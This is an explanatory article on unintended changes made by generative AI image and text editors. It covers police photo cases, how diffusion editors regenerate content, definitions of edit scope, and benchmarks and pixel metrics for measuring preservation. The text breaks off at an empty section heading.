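# Detecting and Limiting Unintended Changes When Generative AI Makes Small Edits

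## How generative tools make an edit, and why the rest can change

Generative AI tools can edit a photograph, a document or a computer program from an instruction in ordinary language, such as "brighten the sky" or "correct the date in paragraph three". They often make other changes too, such as smoothing a bystander's skin, altering the lettering on a shop sign or rewording a sentence that the instruction didn't mention. The source is the image, document or system state before the edit, and the output is what the tool returns. The edit scope is everything that the instruction permits or requires to change. An unintended change is a difference between the source and the output that lies outside the edit scope.

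In September 2026 police in Auckland, New Zealand, posted a photograph on Facebook of an officer and three music-shop workers holding a bass guitar that police had recovered more than three years after it was stolen. The post described a Fender worth $4,299, but the bass in the picture had the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, and one commenter valued it at $600. Police called the photograph "genuine" but said that a staff member had used AI "to enhance the focus", according to News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), an AI-written article that relays reporting by the broadcaster RNZ. The shop's manager told RNZ that the stolen bass was a Fender Jazz American Bass and that it had looked too blurry in the original shot. The claim that AI added the logo rests on the manager's account of the instrument, which is probably right, since the serial number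 matched the stolen Fender. RNZ was still asking police for the unaltered photograph, which would show whether AI added the logo.

In June 2026, the Vancouver police posted an image of seized drugs and cash that the platform X labelled "made with AI". A spokesperson told CTV News that the department had "used software to edit out the names of the accused", and had since replaced the picture with the original, cropped to leave the names out. The police statement did not mention the wrong banknotes for which the case became known. Steacy (2026) described them in *Vancouver police explain 'made with AI' image of seized drugs, cash*, writing that the image "appeared to show $50 bills labelled '20'". The commenters Steacy quotes objected to any use of AI, and one asked whether the police were faking evidence.

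An older case has firmer evidence because the police released the original photograph. In mid-2025, an officer in Westbrook, Maine, asked ChatGPT to add a police badge to a picture of seized drugs, according to The Star's *US police say they mistakenly posted AI-generated drug seizure photo on Facebook* (2025). ChatGPT added the badge, but it also turned the English text on the packaging into gibberish and obscured or removed some of the items, as Police1, a news site for law enforcement, reported. Nobody in the department noticed before posting the picture. When members of the public complained about the lettering, the department's leaders at first assumed that the packaging itself carried gibberish, as drug packaging often does. They found the discrepancies only when the officer produced the original.

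### Copying and regenerating

With a conventional photo editor, the user would have picked a place for the badge, and the program would have overwritten the pixels there. That place is the target region, the part of an image or text where the requested change belongs. A mask is a map of which pixels belong to the target region. Given a mask, a conventional program writes only to those pixels and copies the rest from source to output. Saving the result as a JPEG recompresses the whole picture and shifts many pixel values slightly, but it does not change the label on a banknote. The crop that the Vancouver police eventually used is also a conventional edit, because it discards part of the picture and leaves the rest as it was.

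A generative editor usually regenerates the whole output. According to PetaPixel's *Cops Use ChatGPT to Edit Drugs Bust Photo, Goes Horribly Wrong* (2025), ChatGPT took the uploaded Westbrook photograph as a prompt and made what was in effect a new image resembling it. On this account, the model generated both the badge and the packaging, and the packaging came out nearly right because the model had the original photograph as input.

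A conventional editor leaves part of a picture alone by doing nothing to it, but a generative editor has to accurately reproduce every patch that should stay the same, unless the tool afterwards pastes the source image back outside a mask.

### An image edit, step by step

Most current image editors work in three stages. An encoder compresses the source image into a smaller grid of numbers. A generator then produces a new grid of the same kind, guided by the source and the instruction, and a decoder turns that grid into pixels.

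The encoder compresses the image heavily. Stable Diffusion, an open image model on which researchers built several early editors, stores 4 numbers for each block of 8 by 8 pixels. The original block has 192 numbers (64 pixels with three colour values each), so the compression is 48 to 1. Several newer models store 16 numbers per block, which reduces the compression to 12 to 1.

For the middle stage, a useful description comes from He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Where to Edit*, who studied two open editing models, Qwen-Image-Edit and Step1X-Edit. Both break everything they handle into tokens, which are lists of numbers that each stand for a piece of text or a small patch of image. There are three sets of them: tokens for the instruction, tokens for the source, and tokens for the output. The first two stay fixed throughout. The output tokens begin as pure random noise, and the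 model revises them over a series of steps (28 in these experiments) until they encode a picture. In symbols,

dZ_out/dt = v(Z_text, Z_out(t), Z_source, t)

where each Z is a set of tokens, t is the position in the denoising process, and v is the learned function that gives the direction in which to move the output tokens next. The source appears in this equation only as an input to v. No term holds any part of the output equal to it.

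Inside v, the tokens influence one another through attention. For each token, the model computes a weight for every other token based on its estimated relevance, then uses those weights to mix the other tokens' contents into it. Since all three sets sit in one sequence, an output token in a far corner of the picture draws on the instruction, the whole source, and the rest of the unfinished output. The weights come from a function called softmax, which can make a weight tiny but never exactly zero.

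Some tools work differently. The image generator OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2025 produced image tokens in sequence, much as a language model produces words, but it still generated the output from scratch.

### Where the changes enter

Encoding, the first stage, can change a photograph before the model acts on the instruction. An encoder that keeps only one number in every 12 or 48 must lose some information. Its designers train it so that the decoder can rebuild ordinary photographs convincingly, and large shapes and colours survive this well. Small print and distant faces are more easily lost because they pack a lot of meaning into a few pixels. Even encoding a photograph and decoding it straight away, with no edit, produces a slightly different photograph. The damage to a headstock logo, banknote numerals and the print on drug packaging in the police pictures fits this pattern, but the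 generator could have caused any of these errors by itself.

Attention is the second source of unintended changes. He and colleagues attribute over-editing mainly to the lack of any mechanism for marking where the edit should stop. They write that the denoising process "treats all spatial tokens as equally mutable". In one of their examples, Qwen-Image-Edit made the requested addition but also beautified a person in the picture. In another, it removed what it was asked to remove but also moved an elephant. Sometimes the model noticeably shifted the camera's viewpoint, which alters nearly every pixel. They also mapped which parts of the image the words of an instruction directed attention to. For a request to add a notebook, the map was noisy and included areas unrelated to the notebook.

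They tested the diagnosis by adding the missing mechanism. Their method estimates a mask from the model's own internal signals. At three of the 28 steps, it replaces the output tokens outside the mask with source tokens, mixed with the right amount of noise for that step. On a benchmark of 572 real photographs, this raised Qwen-Image-Edit's preservation score, which measures how closely the output matches the source outside the edit scope, from 90.1 to 94.4. The score for following the instruction barely changed, from 70.8 to 71.2. This is decent evidence that unconfined generation causes a good part of the problem, at least in this model. On Step1X-Edit, the preservation score rose only from 94.0 to 94.8, but that model had less to gain because it already preserved more than Qwen-Image-Edit. It also followed instructions less well, scoring 59.1. The method cannot repair encoding loss in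 either model, because the source tokens it puts back have already been through the encoder.

The third influence is a tendency to produce typical images. A generator learns from a vast number of pictures what pictures usually look like, and it relies on that knowledge most where the source image provides the least information. Sharpening a blurred photograph is close to the worst case. Suppose a blurred photograph shows a bass guitar, and of all the bass guitars that would look the same when blurred, 70 percent have one logo on the headstock and 30 percent have another. A model that has learned those proportions perfectly and picks a logo at random in the same proportions will be wrong 42 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). If it always picks the more common logo, it will still be wrong 30 percent of the time. The blur has destroyed the information, so even a better model cannot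 recover it from the photograph. Leaving the headstock blurred would avoid guessing, but the user has asked for a sharp one.

Sharpening can also produce implausible errors. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) examined an AI-"enhanced" still from a genuine video of immigration agents shooting a man. In the enhanced version, an agent's head and hands were missing, and a leg had merged with a gun on the ground.

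### Faces and the idea of normal

Generative tools seem to make faces more conventionally attractive. In *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo*, Smith (2026) reports that the tool also changed the writer's face, unasked, towards what Smith calls a "better" version. Published photographs already flatter their subjects, and developers often tune image models on pictures that human raters preferred, so the typical face a model learns may well be better-looking than the average person's. This explanation is plausible, but a single anecdote cannot test it.

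BBC Wales ran a more deliberate test in October 2026, which Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) summarises. Its reporters gave five AI tools photographs of people with visible differences, such as scars, birthmarks and skin conditions, and the instruction "make this person normal". ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok at first removed the differences and left clothing and hair unchanged. Claude and Meta AI refused. On a second photograph, Gemini also refused, while ChatGPT and Grok complied again.

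This test is limited evidence of unintended change. The instruction asked for a change to the person, so removing a scar was arguably within the edit's scope, and the untouched clothing and hair suggest the edits were fairly well confined. The test does show what three widely used tools produced when asked for "normal". Jaymie Thomas, co-founder of the group AI Wales, pointed to training data, saying that systems more readily reproduce patterns that are common in it than rare ones. If that explanation is right, the same tendency could alter a face when the instruction concerns something else.

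That may have happened to Rhiannon Morgan, who is from Bridgend and has epidermolytic ichthyosis, a rare genetic skin condition. Her employer ran her photograph in a newsletter, reportedly after using AI only to rearrange images. In the published version, her skin was smoother, and the redness and the hard skin on her hands were gone. The design company Canva said that its product "does not automatically retouch photos" and that it was investigating. Nobody has established which tool or step made the change. Even less is known about a Stanford University student's allegation that AI edits to a dining promotion altered his race and gender, according to IBTimes UK's *Stanford Student Says Ad Left Him Feeling 'Erased' After AI Edits* (2026).

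Cases like these reach the news because somebody recognised the person or object, so they don't show how often such changes occur. Probably nobody would notice an altered stranger in the background of a holiday photograph.

### Retyping a document and patching it

Tools that use language models can also either regenerate unchanged content or copy it, and copying, the better option, is easier to build for text. If a user pastes in a contract and asks for one date to be corrected, the model can be asked to return the full corrected contract. The model reads the instruction and the source as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). It assigns a probability to every token that could come first in its answer, picks one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats until the document is finished. It never executes a copy command. Each unchanged word appears in the output because the model rated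 it the most likely continuation, given that the word comes next in the source.

Models are very good at retyping text, but a long document has many places where they can make a mistake. If a model reproduces each token correctly with probability 0.9999, a figure chosen only for illustration, and errors are independent, the chance that it retypes 5,000 tokens without a mistake is 0.9999 to the power of 5,000, or about 61 percent. Real errors are not independent, and they should cluster where the source is unusual, because there it differs from what the model would otherwise predict. A rare spelling of a surname, a deliberately odd phrase in a quotation or an unexpected figure in a table is at more risk than a standard clause. Because the model conditions each new token on what it has already written, one altered word may also lead it to change the rest of the sentence to fit.

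Encoding loss, however, is rare with plain text, because the tokenisers in most current language models can turn it into tokens and back again exactly. If a tool first has to extract the text from a PDF or a word-processor file, footnotes, formatting and tracked changes may be lost before the text reaches the model.

The other approach is to have the model write a patch, which describes only the change, such as replacing "14 March" with "15 March" in clause 7. An ordinary program then applies the patch and copies everything else character for character. Many AI coding tools work this way, partly because generating ten tokens costs less than generating 5,000. A patch limits changes to text much as a mask limits changes to an image in a conventional photo editor. The model can still get the new date wrong, choose a search phrase that also occurs in clause 12, or replace a whole paragraph when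 changing one word would do. But its mistakes stay inside the passages that the patch names, which a person can read in a few seconds.

Patches work poorly for edits that affect most of a document. Putting a whole report into the past tense changes almost every sentence, so a patch would be about as long as the report. Images have no equally natural patch format, because a new object may cast a shadow or appear in a mirror. Someone has to decide how far the target region extends before a program can copy the rest from the original.

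## Which changes count as unintended

How far the target region extends depends on what the instruction allows, and an instruction rarely allows only one output. For example, *3DCodeEdit* (2026), a benchmark in which language models edit programs that draw 3D objects, includes the instruction "make the backrest taller", which many different heights would satisfy. A grader who compared every output with a single correct answer would mark down good edits, so the benchmark uses checklists with one item for each requested change and one for preserving everything else.

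### The edit scope as a set of allowed outputs

The same idea gives a definition. Call the source x and the output y, and let A be the set of all outputs that would properly carry out the instruction on x. Let D(x, y) be the list of differences between source and output, described in ordinary terms such as "the shop sign has different lettering". A difference in D(x, y) is

- required, if it appears in D(x, a) for every a in A;
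- permitted, if it appears in D(x, a) for some a in A but not for all;
- unintended, if it appears in D(x, a) for no a in A.

The edit scope consists of the changes a request requires and those it permits, and any other change is unintended. If a user asks for a lamp on the desk, adding the lamp is required, making it brass is permitted, and adding new curtains is unintended.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding which outputs belong to A. An output belongs to A if the instruction, read together with the source, permits it. It isn't enough that the user would tolerate the output, because that standard would allow any change too small to notice. Unintended changes can also be harmless. A slightly different cloud and a different dose on a medicine label are equally unintended. How much each change matters is a separate question, which medical imaging researchers address by distinguishing benign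 from impactful hallucinations.

An output can also contain only permitted changes and still be wrong. Suppose a user asks for a lamp at one end of a shelf, left or right, and the tool draws it at the left end with the shadow it would cast from the right end. Each change appears in some allowed output, but no allowed output has both, so the tool has failed to carry out the instruction properly. In *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) call such failures "unimplemented changes" and distinguish them from unintended changes.

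Published definitions differ in how they treat permitted changes. *VEFX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for video editing, counts any clearly visible change to a non-target element as unintended if the instruction does not require it. Taken literally, that could include a plate under a newly added cake. Chen and colleagues remove from their list of unintended changes whatever the instruction requests or directly implies, which is closer to the definition above. Given the instruction "Include a delicious cake", their system added one but replaced the dish already in the picture. They call the instruction ambiguous and count the result as a failure. The failure label seems right, since "include" means adding something and does not permit removing other food.

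Researchers who edit facts inside language models also use the term "locality", but they mean that changing a model's weights should not change its answers to unrelated questions.

### Unrequested changes inside the target region

Unintended changes can occur in the object the user wanted to edit. If the instruction is to paint a red car blue and the output shows a blue car with different wheels, the new wheels are an unintended change. Because they lie inside any mask drawn around the car, pasting the source image back outside the mask would not restore the original wheels.

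*UnicEdit-10M* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers both kinds of unintended change. It uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to score each edit for "Non-edit Consistency". The prompt lists changes within the target, such as a new shape when the user requested only a new colour, separately from changes elsewhere in the picture. The two kinds need different checks. A program can compare pixels outside the target region, but the pixels inside it are supposed to change, so somebody has to judge which properties of the object should have stayed the same.

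People are not very consistent in judging which changes are unintended. In *EditInspector*, Yosef, Yanuka and colleagues (2025) had three crowdworkers assess each of 783 edits from MagicBrush, a collection of edits made with masks. The labels were "Accurate", "Accurate, But Unexpected", "Inaccurate, Reflects Instruction" and "Inaccurate". By majority vote, 77 percent of the edits were "Accurate, But Unexpected" and only 8 percent were "Accurate". In one case the editor turned a teardrop-shaped cutout into a star, as instructed, but the star had a tilted edge and the material around it looked different.

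The 77 percent includes every departure from what a worker expected, even poor workmanship, so it is not a rate of unintended changes. Odd shapes and proportions were among the most common complaints. A badly drawn star would count even if the edit made no unrequested changes to the material around it. The workers also reached only fair agreement on these labels by the usual statistical standard.

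Yosef and colleagues collected lists of differences from annotators, who found six per edit on average. For the instruction "Let the floor be made of wood", the annotators listed the new floor, an added door, a fridge and a yellow box that both extended further down, text missing from the box, and an image that replaced other text. Only the new floor was requested, and none of the other changes follows from having a wooden floor.

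### Hard cases

Some unrequested changes are necessary consequences of the request, meaning that the output would contradict the requested change without them. If a user asks to remove a lit lamp from a photograph, the edit must also remove the lamp's light on the wall, its shadow, and the shadows that other objects cast in its light.

In a computer program, renaming a function requires updating every place that calls it, or the program will fail. Changing an unrelated function that happens to share the name would be an unintended change. Updating comments that mention the old name is probably permitted, since most programmers would want that. This case is easier than the lamp because it has a fairly good test, which is whether the program behaves exactly as it did before.

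Unintended changes are harder to define in documents. Suppose a report lists costs of £1,200, £950 and £480 but gives the total as £2,360, with two digits swapped, and a user asks for the total to be corrected to £2,630. The summary on page one reads "spending was £2,360, within the budget of £2,500". Leaving the old figure there would make the report inconsistent, but changing only the figure would make "within the budget" false. The conclusion would have to change too, which the user may not have foreseen. If the old total also appears in a quotation from last month's minutes, it should stay, because the quotation is accurate. A cautious tool would correct the total and point out the summary sentence to the user before rewriting it.

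"Make it look better" has no clear scope. Some users would want more light, a tighter crop or smoother skin, and others would object, so two reasonable people could draw up quite different versions of A. The definition still excludes some outputs, since asking for a better-looking portrait does not permit replacing the person in it. Similarly, in the case of the Auckland police photograph, a request "to enhance the focus" permits sharper edges but not another maker's logo on the guitar.

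Ambiguity is common even in instructions written for testing. For *3DCodeEdit*, human annotators first threw out ambiguous instructions. A language model then checked the rest for more than one possible reading, such as whether "about 50% larger" refers to diameter or area. (A circle with a 50 percent larger diameter has 125 percent more area.) This second screening led to revisions of 787 of the 2,592 instructions, or 30 percent. Chen and colleagues warn that a vague instruction such as "make it different" produces false failures, because the evaluator "cannot determine the intended boundary". They train only on instructions that name a single object, and for additions they want a location with enough empty space. These choices are sensible for an experiment, but they make the scope clearer in tests than in ordinary use.

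### Is every difference outside the mask an error?

Many evaluations avoid these questions by treating every difference outside the mask as an error. The reasoning behind this can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. The mask covers the whole target region.
2. Everything that the instruction requires or permits takes place inside the target region.
3. A change that the instruction neither requires nor permits is an error.
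4. Therefore, every change outside the mask is an error.

The third premise is nearly a definition, and the first depends only on how carefully someone draws the mask. The argument also needs a tolerance for tiny pixel changes, such as those from saving a JPEG. The second premise is the weak one. If the mask follows the outline of a lamp, the lamp's light on the far wall lies outside it, so a tool that correctly darkens the wall gets a worse preservation score than one that leaves the wall lit.

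The scoring prompts of Ye and colleagues have this problem. One prompt tells the judging model to penalise any visual change outside the edited regions "regardless of its magnitude". A model that followed this instruction literally would penalise a correctly darkened wall. Yet the same prompt also tells the model to penalise missing shadows, and a second prompt, for complex edits, tells it to deduct points when the editor ignores required effects on other objects.

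The usual reply is that the evaluator can list the necessary consequences in advance and extend the mask to cover them, which makes the second premise true by construction. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) does this for one kind of consequence. Its judging prompt reclassifies an object's apparent disappearance as an "Acceptable Side Effect" if the object now lies directly behind or underneath something newly added. Software engineers sometimes write the opposite list, called a frame condition, of what an operation must leave unchanged.

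I find the reply convincing for small, local edits, but the list should give the kind of change allowed as well as the place. For example, the wall behind the lamp may get darker but may not get new wallpaper, and a larger mask alone would allow both changes.

*PICABench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) builds such a list for 900 edits. Annotators marked the regions where physical effects should appear, such as a reflecting surface or the ground under an object. GPT-5 then drafted four or five yes-or-no questions per edit, which people reviewed. The questions cover eight kinds of effect, including shadows, reflections, refraction, the bending of materials and changes of season or weather. With plain instructions, the best model, GPT-Image-1.5, got 67 percent of the answers right when GPT-5 was the judge and 57 percent when the judge was an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. By either score, the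 best editor of 2025 missed a good share of the consequences.

They also tested whether spelling out the expected effects in the instruction helps. The table gives the share of physical effects that three models got right, and how closely the pixels outside the edited area matched the source, in decibels (higher is closer).

| Model | Effects correct, plain instruction | Effects correct, explicit instruction | Match outside edit, plain | Match outside edit, explicit |
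|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 45.1% | 65.6% | 28.4 dB | 15.2 dB |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 48.9% | 63.3% | 24.6 dB | 21.5 dB |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 58.3% | 68.0% | 19.4 dB | 18.0 dB |

All three models improved on the physics but matched the source less well. Pu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between realism and preservation. Part of it may instead come from the measurement, if correct shadows and reflections fell outside the masks and counted as damage. That measurement problem cannot easily explain Bagel's result. With explicit instructions, Bagel and FLUX.1 Kontext got a similar share of effects right, so they presumably made a similar amount of required change. Yet Bagel's match to the source was about 6 decibels worse, or roughly four times the squared error, and most of that gap is probably unintended change.

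Listing an edit's expected consequences doesn't help identify unintended changes when those consequences affect the whole picture. Turning day into night should alter nearly every pixel, so an accurate mask would cover everything and leave nothing outside it to check. A close match to the original can then be a bad sign. When Pu and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1 Kontext on 400,000 edits built from real video, its match on such scene-wide edits rose from 12.5 to 40.2 decibels, while its accuracy on the physics fell from 48.8 to 44.6 percent. The most likely explanation is that the model was no longer making much of the requested change.

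### Does spillover show knowledge of the world?

In *Edit Spillover as a Probe*, Li and Chu (2026) argue that evaluators give too little credit to some changes outside the target region. In their main example, a user asked an editing model to change a shop sign from "Old Wang Noodle House" to "Xinhua Bookstore". The model also changed a distant menu from "Old Wang Special Noodles" to "Xinhua Special Noodles". They call such changes spillover, and their framework, EditSpilloverProbe, uses them to study what editing models have learned about real-world relationships.

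One study ran five editing models on 200 images, mostly app screenshots, receipts and street scenes with Chinese text, each with a box around the text to be replaced. A program compared each edited image with its source outside the box, ignored small differences, and grouped the changed pixels into regions. The share of pixels outside the box that changed ranged from 3.49 percent for Qwen-2511 to 11.46 percent for Nano Banana.

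The program then sorted the regions into four types, based on whether each was near the box and whether it was related to the edited text. A region counted as near if its centre was within 1.5 box diagonals of the box's centre. It counted as related if its similarity to the edited text was above 0.80, measured with CLIP, a model that turns images into lists of numbers for comparison.

| Type | Distance | Related? | Li and Chu's interpretation | Nano Banana | Qwen-2511 |
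|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Near | No | Leakage of attention | 17.5% | 9.4% |
| Semantic | Far | Yes | Knowledge of the world | 31.2% | 40.5% |
| Mixed | Near | Yes | Ambiguous | 12.9% | 11.2% |
| Random | Far | No | Noise | 38.3% | 38.9% |

Li and Chu's main evidence is that the amount of spillover falls steeply with distance from the box, while the proportion of changed regions that count as related stays roughly level, at 39 to 53 percent for Nano Banana and 49 to 58 percent for Qwen-2511. They call this "direct evidence" that semantic spillover reflects real understanding because, they argue, mere leakage would fade with distance.

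The numbers do not support that claim. The threshold of 0.80 is about the median of all the similarity scores, so about half of the regions automatically count as related. If similarity had nothing to do with distance, the line would stay level near 50 percent, as it does. CLIP also responds largely to appearance, as Li and Chu acknowledge, and any two crops of printed text score about 0.78 on average. To show that the models pick out related content, the study would have to compare changed regions with unchanged ones at the same distance, but it reports no such comparison. It describes three control groups that could have helped, including one with related text far from the box and one with only unrelated text there, but gives no results for them.

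Li and Chu also make a mistake in ranking the models. They set aside Seedream 4.5 because its spillover is so fragmented, then name Nano Banana as the strongest of the rest, with 27.8 semantic regions per image. But their own results give higher figures for FireRed (29.0) and WanX 2.6 (36.2).

The noodle menu is better evidence than the statistics. Random redrawing is unlikely to have put the new shop's name in the right place, so the model had probably linked the two pieces of text. How much of the scene's meaning it captured is less clear, because the edited image shows a bookstore that sells noodles. A convincing test would place the old shop name and an unrelated name at equal distances from the sign, in the same size and lettering, and count how often each one changed.

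Even with a positive result, the menu change would still be unintended. Li and Chu suggest that evaluators should treat semantic spillover as beneficial, but knowledge of the world could only explain why the model made the change. The instruction covered only the text in the box, and an old menu can still exist alongside a new sign, whereas a lamp's light cannot remain once the lamp is removed. A user who wanted the name changed everywhere could have asked for that.

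## Measuring what an image edit leaves unchanged

The most direct way to look for unintended changes is to compare the source and the output pixel by pixel outside the mask. Researchers usually reduce the comparison to one preservation score, and most published tests use one of four formulas or a close variant.

### Pixel errors and the altered logo

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between matching pixels. Suppose N pixels lie outside the mask, and pixel i has the value x_i in the source and y_i in the output, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Then

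MSE = (1/N) × Σ (x_i − y_i)²

where the sum runs over those N pixels only. For a colour image, the average also covers the three colour values. An exact copy scores 0, and one pixel that is off by 10 levels counts as much as 100 pixels that are each off by 1.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same number on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 × log10(255² / MSE)

A higher PSNR is better, and an increase of 10 decibels means the mean squared error (MSE) is one tenth as large. For any one picture, MSE and PSNR rank outputs in the same order.

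Both measures need the two pictures to line up. A generative editor may shift the whole image by a pixel or two, and along the edge of black lettering on white paper even a one-pixel shift produces errors of up to 255 levels, although the words stay the same. *GIE-Bench* (Qian, Lu and colleagues, 2025) therefore matches distinctive points in the two pictures and aligns them before comparing. However, this alignment can hide a real unintended change if the editor has moved the camera's viewpoint.

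Averaging causes a more serious problem. Suppose 900,000 pixels lie outside the mask. One tool changes every pixel of a 40-by-40-pixel logo by 100 levels and copies the rest exactly. A second tool keeps the logo but re-encodes the picture, which shifts every pixel by 5 levels, a change few people would notice.

| Change outside the mask | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Altered logo | 1,600 × 100² / 900,000 = 17.8 | 35.6 dB |
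| Harmless re-encoding | 5² = 25 | 34.2 dB |

The tool that altered the logo gets the better score because the logo fills less than 0.2 percent of the area, so the large errors there barely affect the average.

### SSIM and LPIPS

Structural similarity (SSIM), which dates from 2004, compares small overlapping windows, often 11 by 11 pixels, instead of single pixels. For a window x in the source and the matching window y in the output,

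SSIM(x, y) = [(2 μx μy + C1) (2 σxy + C2)] / [(μx² + μy² + C1) (σx² + σy² + C2)]

Here μ is a window's average brightness and σ² is its variance, a measure of contrast. The covariance σxy is high when light and dark fall in the same places in both windows. The small constants C1 and C2, usually 6.5 and 58.5 on the 0-to-255 scale, keep the formula stable in dark or flat areas. Identical windows score 1, and the preservation score is the average score of the windows outside the mask.

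SSIM's ranking of the two tools depends on the kind of re-encoding. If every pixel becomes 5 levels brighter, contrast and pattern stay the same, and the score is about 0.999 at medium brightness. The altered logo touches about 2,500 windows, and even if all of them scored 0, the average would be 0.997. SSIM then correctly ranks the re-encoding above the altered logo, but both scores round to 1.00 at two decimals. If the re-encoding makes some pixels brighter and others darker at random, SSIM in a flat area such as a clear sky falls to about 0.70, calculated as 58.5 / (58.5 + 25). The altered logo then looks much better than the re-encoding again.

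Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), from 2018, passes both pictures through a neural network built to recognise objects and compares the network's internal responses:

LPIPS(x, y) = Σ_l (1/N_l) × Σ_p ‖ w_l ⊙ (f_lp(x) − f_lp(y)) ‖²

Here f_lp(x) is the list of responses at layer l and position p, rescaled to length 1, and N_l is the number of positions in that layer. The weights w_l, which multiply the differences one by one, come from experiments in which people chose which distorted patch looked closer to an original. Lower scores are better. To apply LPIPS only outside the mask, an evaluator can average over the positions there, or first paint the target region the same colour in both pictures. LPIPS matches human perception better than PSNR does, but it also averages over the picture, so a change to a small logo has little effect on the score.

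### Looking for the worst patch

The ranking reverses if we use the largest local error instead of the average. To find it, we divide the picture into patches of 20 by 20 pixels and compute the MSE of each. Wherever the logo sits, at least one patch lies entirely inside it and has an MSE of 100² = 10,000, which is a PSNR of 8.1 dB. The worst patch of the re-encoded picture still has an MSE of 25, or 34.2 dB.

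A maximum also rises when an edge shifts slightly or a leaf moves, so it works better for finding places to inspect than for grading editors. Other programs can then examine those places. Text recognition would read "Fender" in one picture and "Squier" in the other, but the same word in both if the picture had only been re-encoded. It would probably also have detected the gibberish on the packaging in the Westbrook police photograph, though it misreads small print, which causes false alarms. An object detector, which lists the things in a picture, could have reported the items missing from that photograph. It would not help much with the logo, since both pictures contain a bass guitar.

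### Editors that change too little

No preservation score is enough by itself, because an editor that returns the source untouched gets a perfect score. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Preservation and Modification*, showed how strongly this biases the usual measures. For each instruction, they compared a good edit that they had checked by hand, the source with random noise added, and a new picture generated from the instruction alone. A sound measure should rate the good edit best. LPIPS rated the noisy source above the good edit every time, and pixel distance did so 83 percent of the time. But CLIPScore, which compares a picture with a text and ignores the source, rated the newly generated picture above the good edit in 83 percent of cases.

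Their own measure, BPM, scores both aspects. A language model uses the instruction to name the object before and after the edit and to determine whether it should move or change size. Detection and segmentation programs then find the object in both pictures. The mask covers both outlines, since moving a cup should change both the place it left and the place it reached. BPM combines four scores: whether the object's position is right, whether its size is right, whether it changed in the direction the instruction describes, and how closely the pixels outside the mask match the original. BPM chose the good edit 87 percent of the time, against 78 percent for GPT-4o acting as a judge. For pairs of local edits of the same picture that people had rated, BPM matched people's preference in 80 percent of cases, GPT-4o in 75 percent and LPIPS in 68 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

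Using the mask to exclude the edited area from the pixel distance made little difference. When people rated preservation alone, pixel distance outside the mask agreed with them in 76 to 89 percent of comparisons, depending on the editors involved. Pixel distance over the whole picture agreed in 74 to 89 percent. Most of these edits were probably small enough that the two measures covered nearly the same pixels.

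A score that combines preservation and instruction-following can still reward an editor for doing nothing. *DLEBench* (Hong, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten editors on 1,889 edits to small objects, most of which fill less than 1 percent of the picture. It graded instruction-following and visual consistency on separate four-point scales, rescaled both to 0–100, and averaged them for the headline result. Under its rules, an editor that returned every source image untouched would get 0 for instructions and 100 for consistency, averaging 50. Seven of the ten editors averaged below 50. The two separate scores are much more informative than the average.

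### What the benchmarks found

The next table shows both kinds of score for some of the editors in three benchmarks. Scores are comparable only within a benchmark.

| Benchmark | Editor | Following the instruction | Preserving the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIE-Bench | GPT-Image-1 | 85.0% correct | 13.4 dB |
| GIE-Bench | OneDiffusion | 29.8% correct | 26.2 dB |
| DLEBench | Gemini 3 Pro | 49.0 of 100 | 82.1 of 100 |
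| DLEBench | GPT-Image-1 | 45.3 of 100 | 35.2 of 100 |
| DLEBench | Bagel-Think | 35.6 of 100 | 86.4 of 100 |
| GEditBench v2 | GPT Image 1.5 | 1,260 Elo | 846 Elo |
| GEditBench v2 | Nano Banana Pro | 1,126 Elo | 1,108 Elo |
| GEditBench v2 | GLM-Image | 787 Elo | 1,109 Elo |

GIE-Bench is now mainly of historical interest, since newer editors have replaced the ones it tested. It has 1,080 edits of 856 photographs and illustrations, with masks that people checked. For each edit, GPT-4o wrote a multiple-choice question, such as what colour the mug is, and later answered it by looking at the edited image. GPT-4o got only 17 percent right when shown the unedited pictures, so the questions test the edit. GPT-Image-1, OpenAI's editor at the time, followed instructions far better than the runner-up, OmniGen, which scored 61 percent. But GPT-Image-1 ranked eighth of ten editors on MSE, PSNR and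 SSIM outside the mask.

GPT-Image-1 came third on another measure, which uses CLIP to compare the unmasked areas. CLIP is more sensitive to what a picture shows than to its exact pixels. The editor seems to have redrawn the background while keeping the same kinds of things in it. That may be good enough for trees in a holiday photograph, but it isn't for the numerals on a banknote.

Qian and colleagues also asked four people to rate 100 edits by each of the older editors. Their ratings and the masked measures ranked the editors similarly, with correlations from 0.83 to 0.95. GPT-Image-1, for which the measures give sharply different results, was not yet available for that study. The correlations are also based on each editor's overall results across many pictures, and a measure can rank editors correctly while missing an altered logo in one photograph.

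The newest of the three, *GEditBench v2* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), has 1,200 instructions based on requests that people posted online. Models acting as judges compared the outputs of 16 editors two at a time. The results were converted into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict how often one player will beat another from the gap between their ratings. Nano Banana Pro leads GPT Image 1.5 by 262 points on consistency, so by the standard Elo formula it should win about 82 percent of their comparisons on that measure, but GPT Image 1.5 should win about 68 percent of their comparisons on following instructions.

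GLM-Image had the highest rating for consistency and the lowest for following instructions. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to under-editing, since an editor that barely changes a picture is less likely to damage it. Nano Banana Pro came second on both, so an editor doesn't have to sacrifice much of one for the other.

DLEBench suggests another reason for poor preservation. Hong and colleagues report that when GPT-Image-1 could not find a small target, it often altered something else, while Bagel-Think tended to leave the image unchanged. For a user who wants one small correction, a failed edit that changes nothing is usually better than one that changes the wrong thing, because the failure is easy to notice and the user only has to try again.

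### Edits with one right answer

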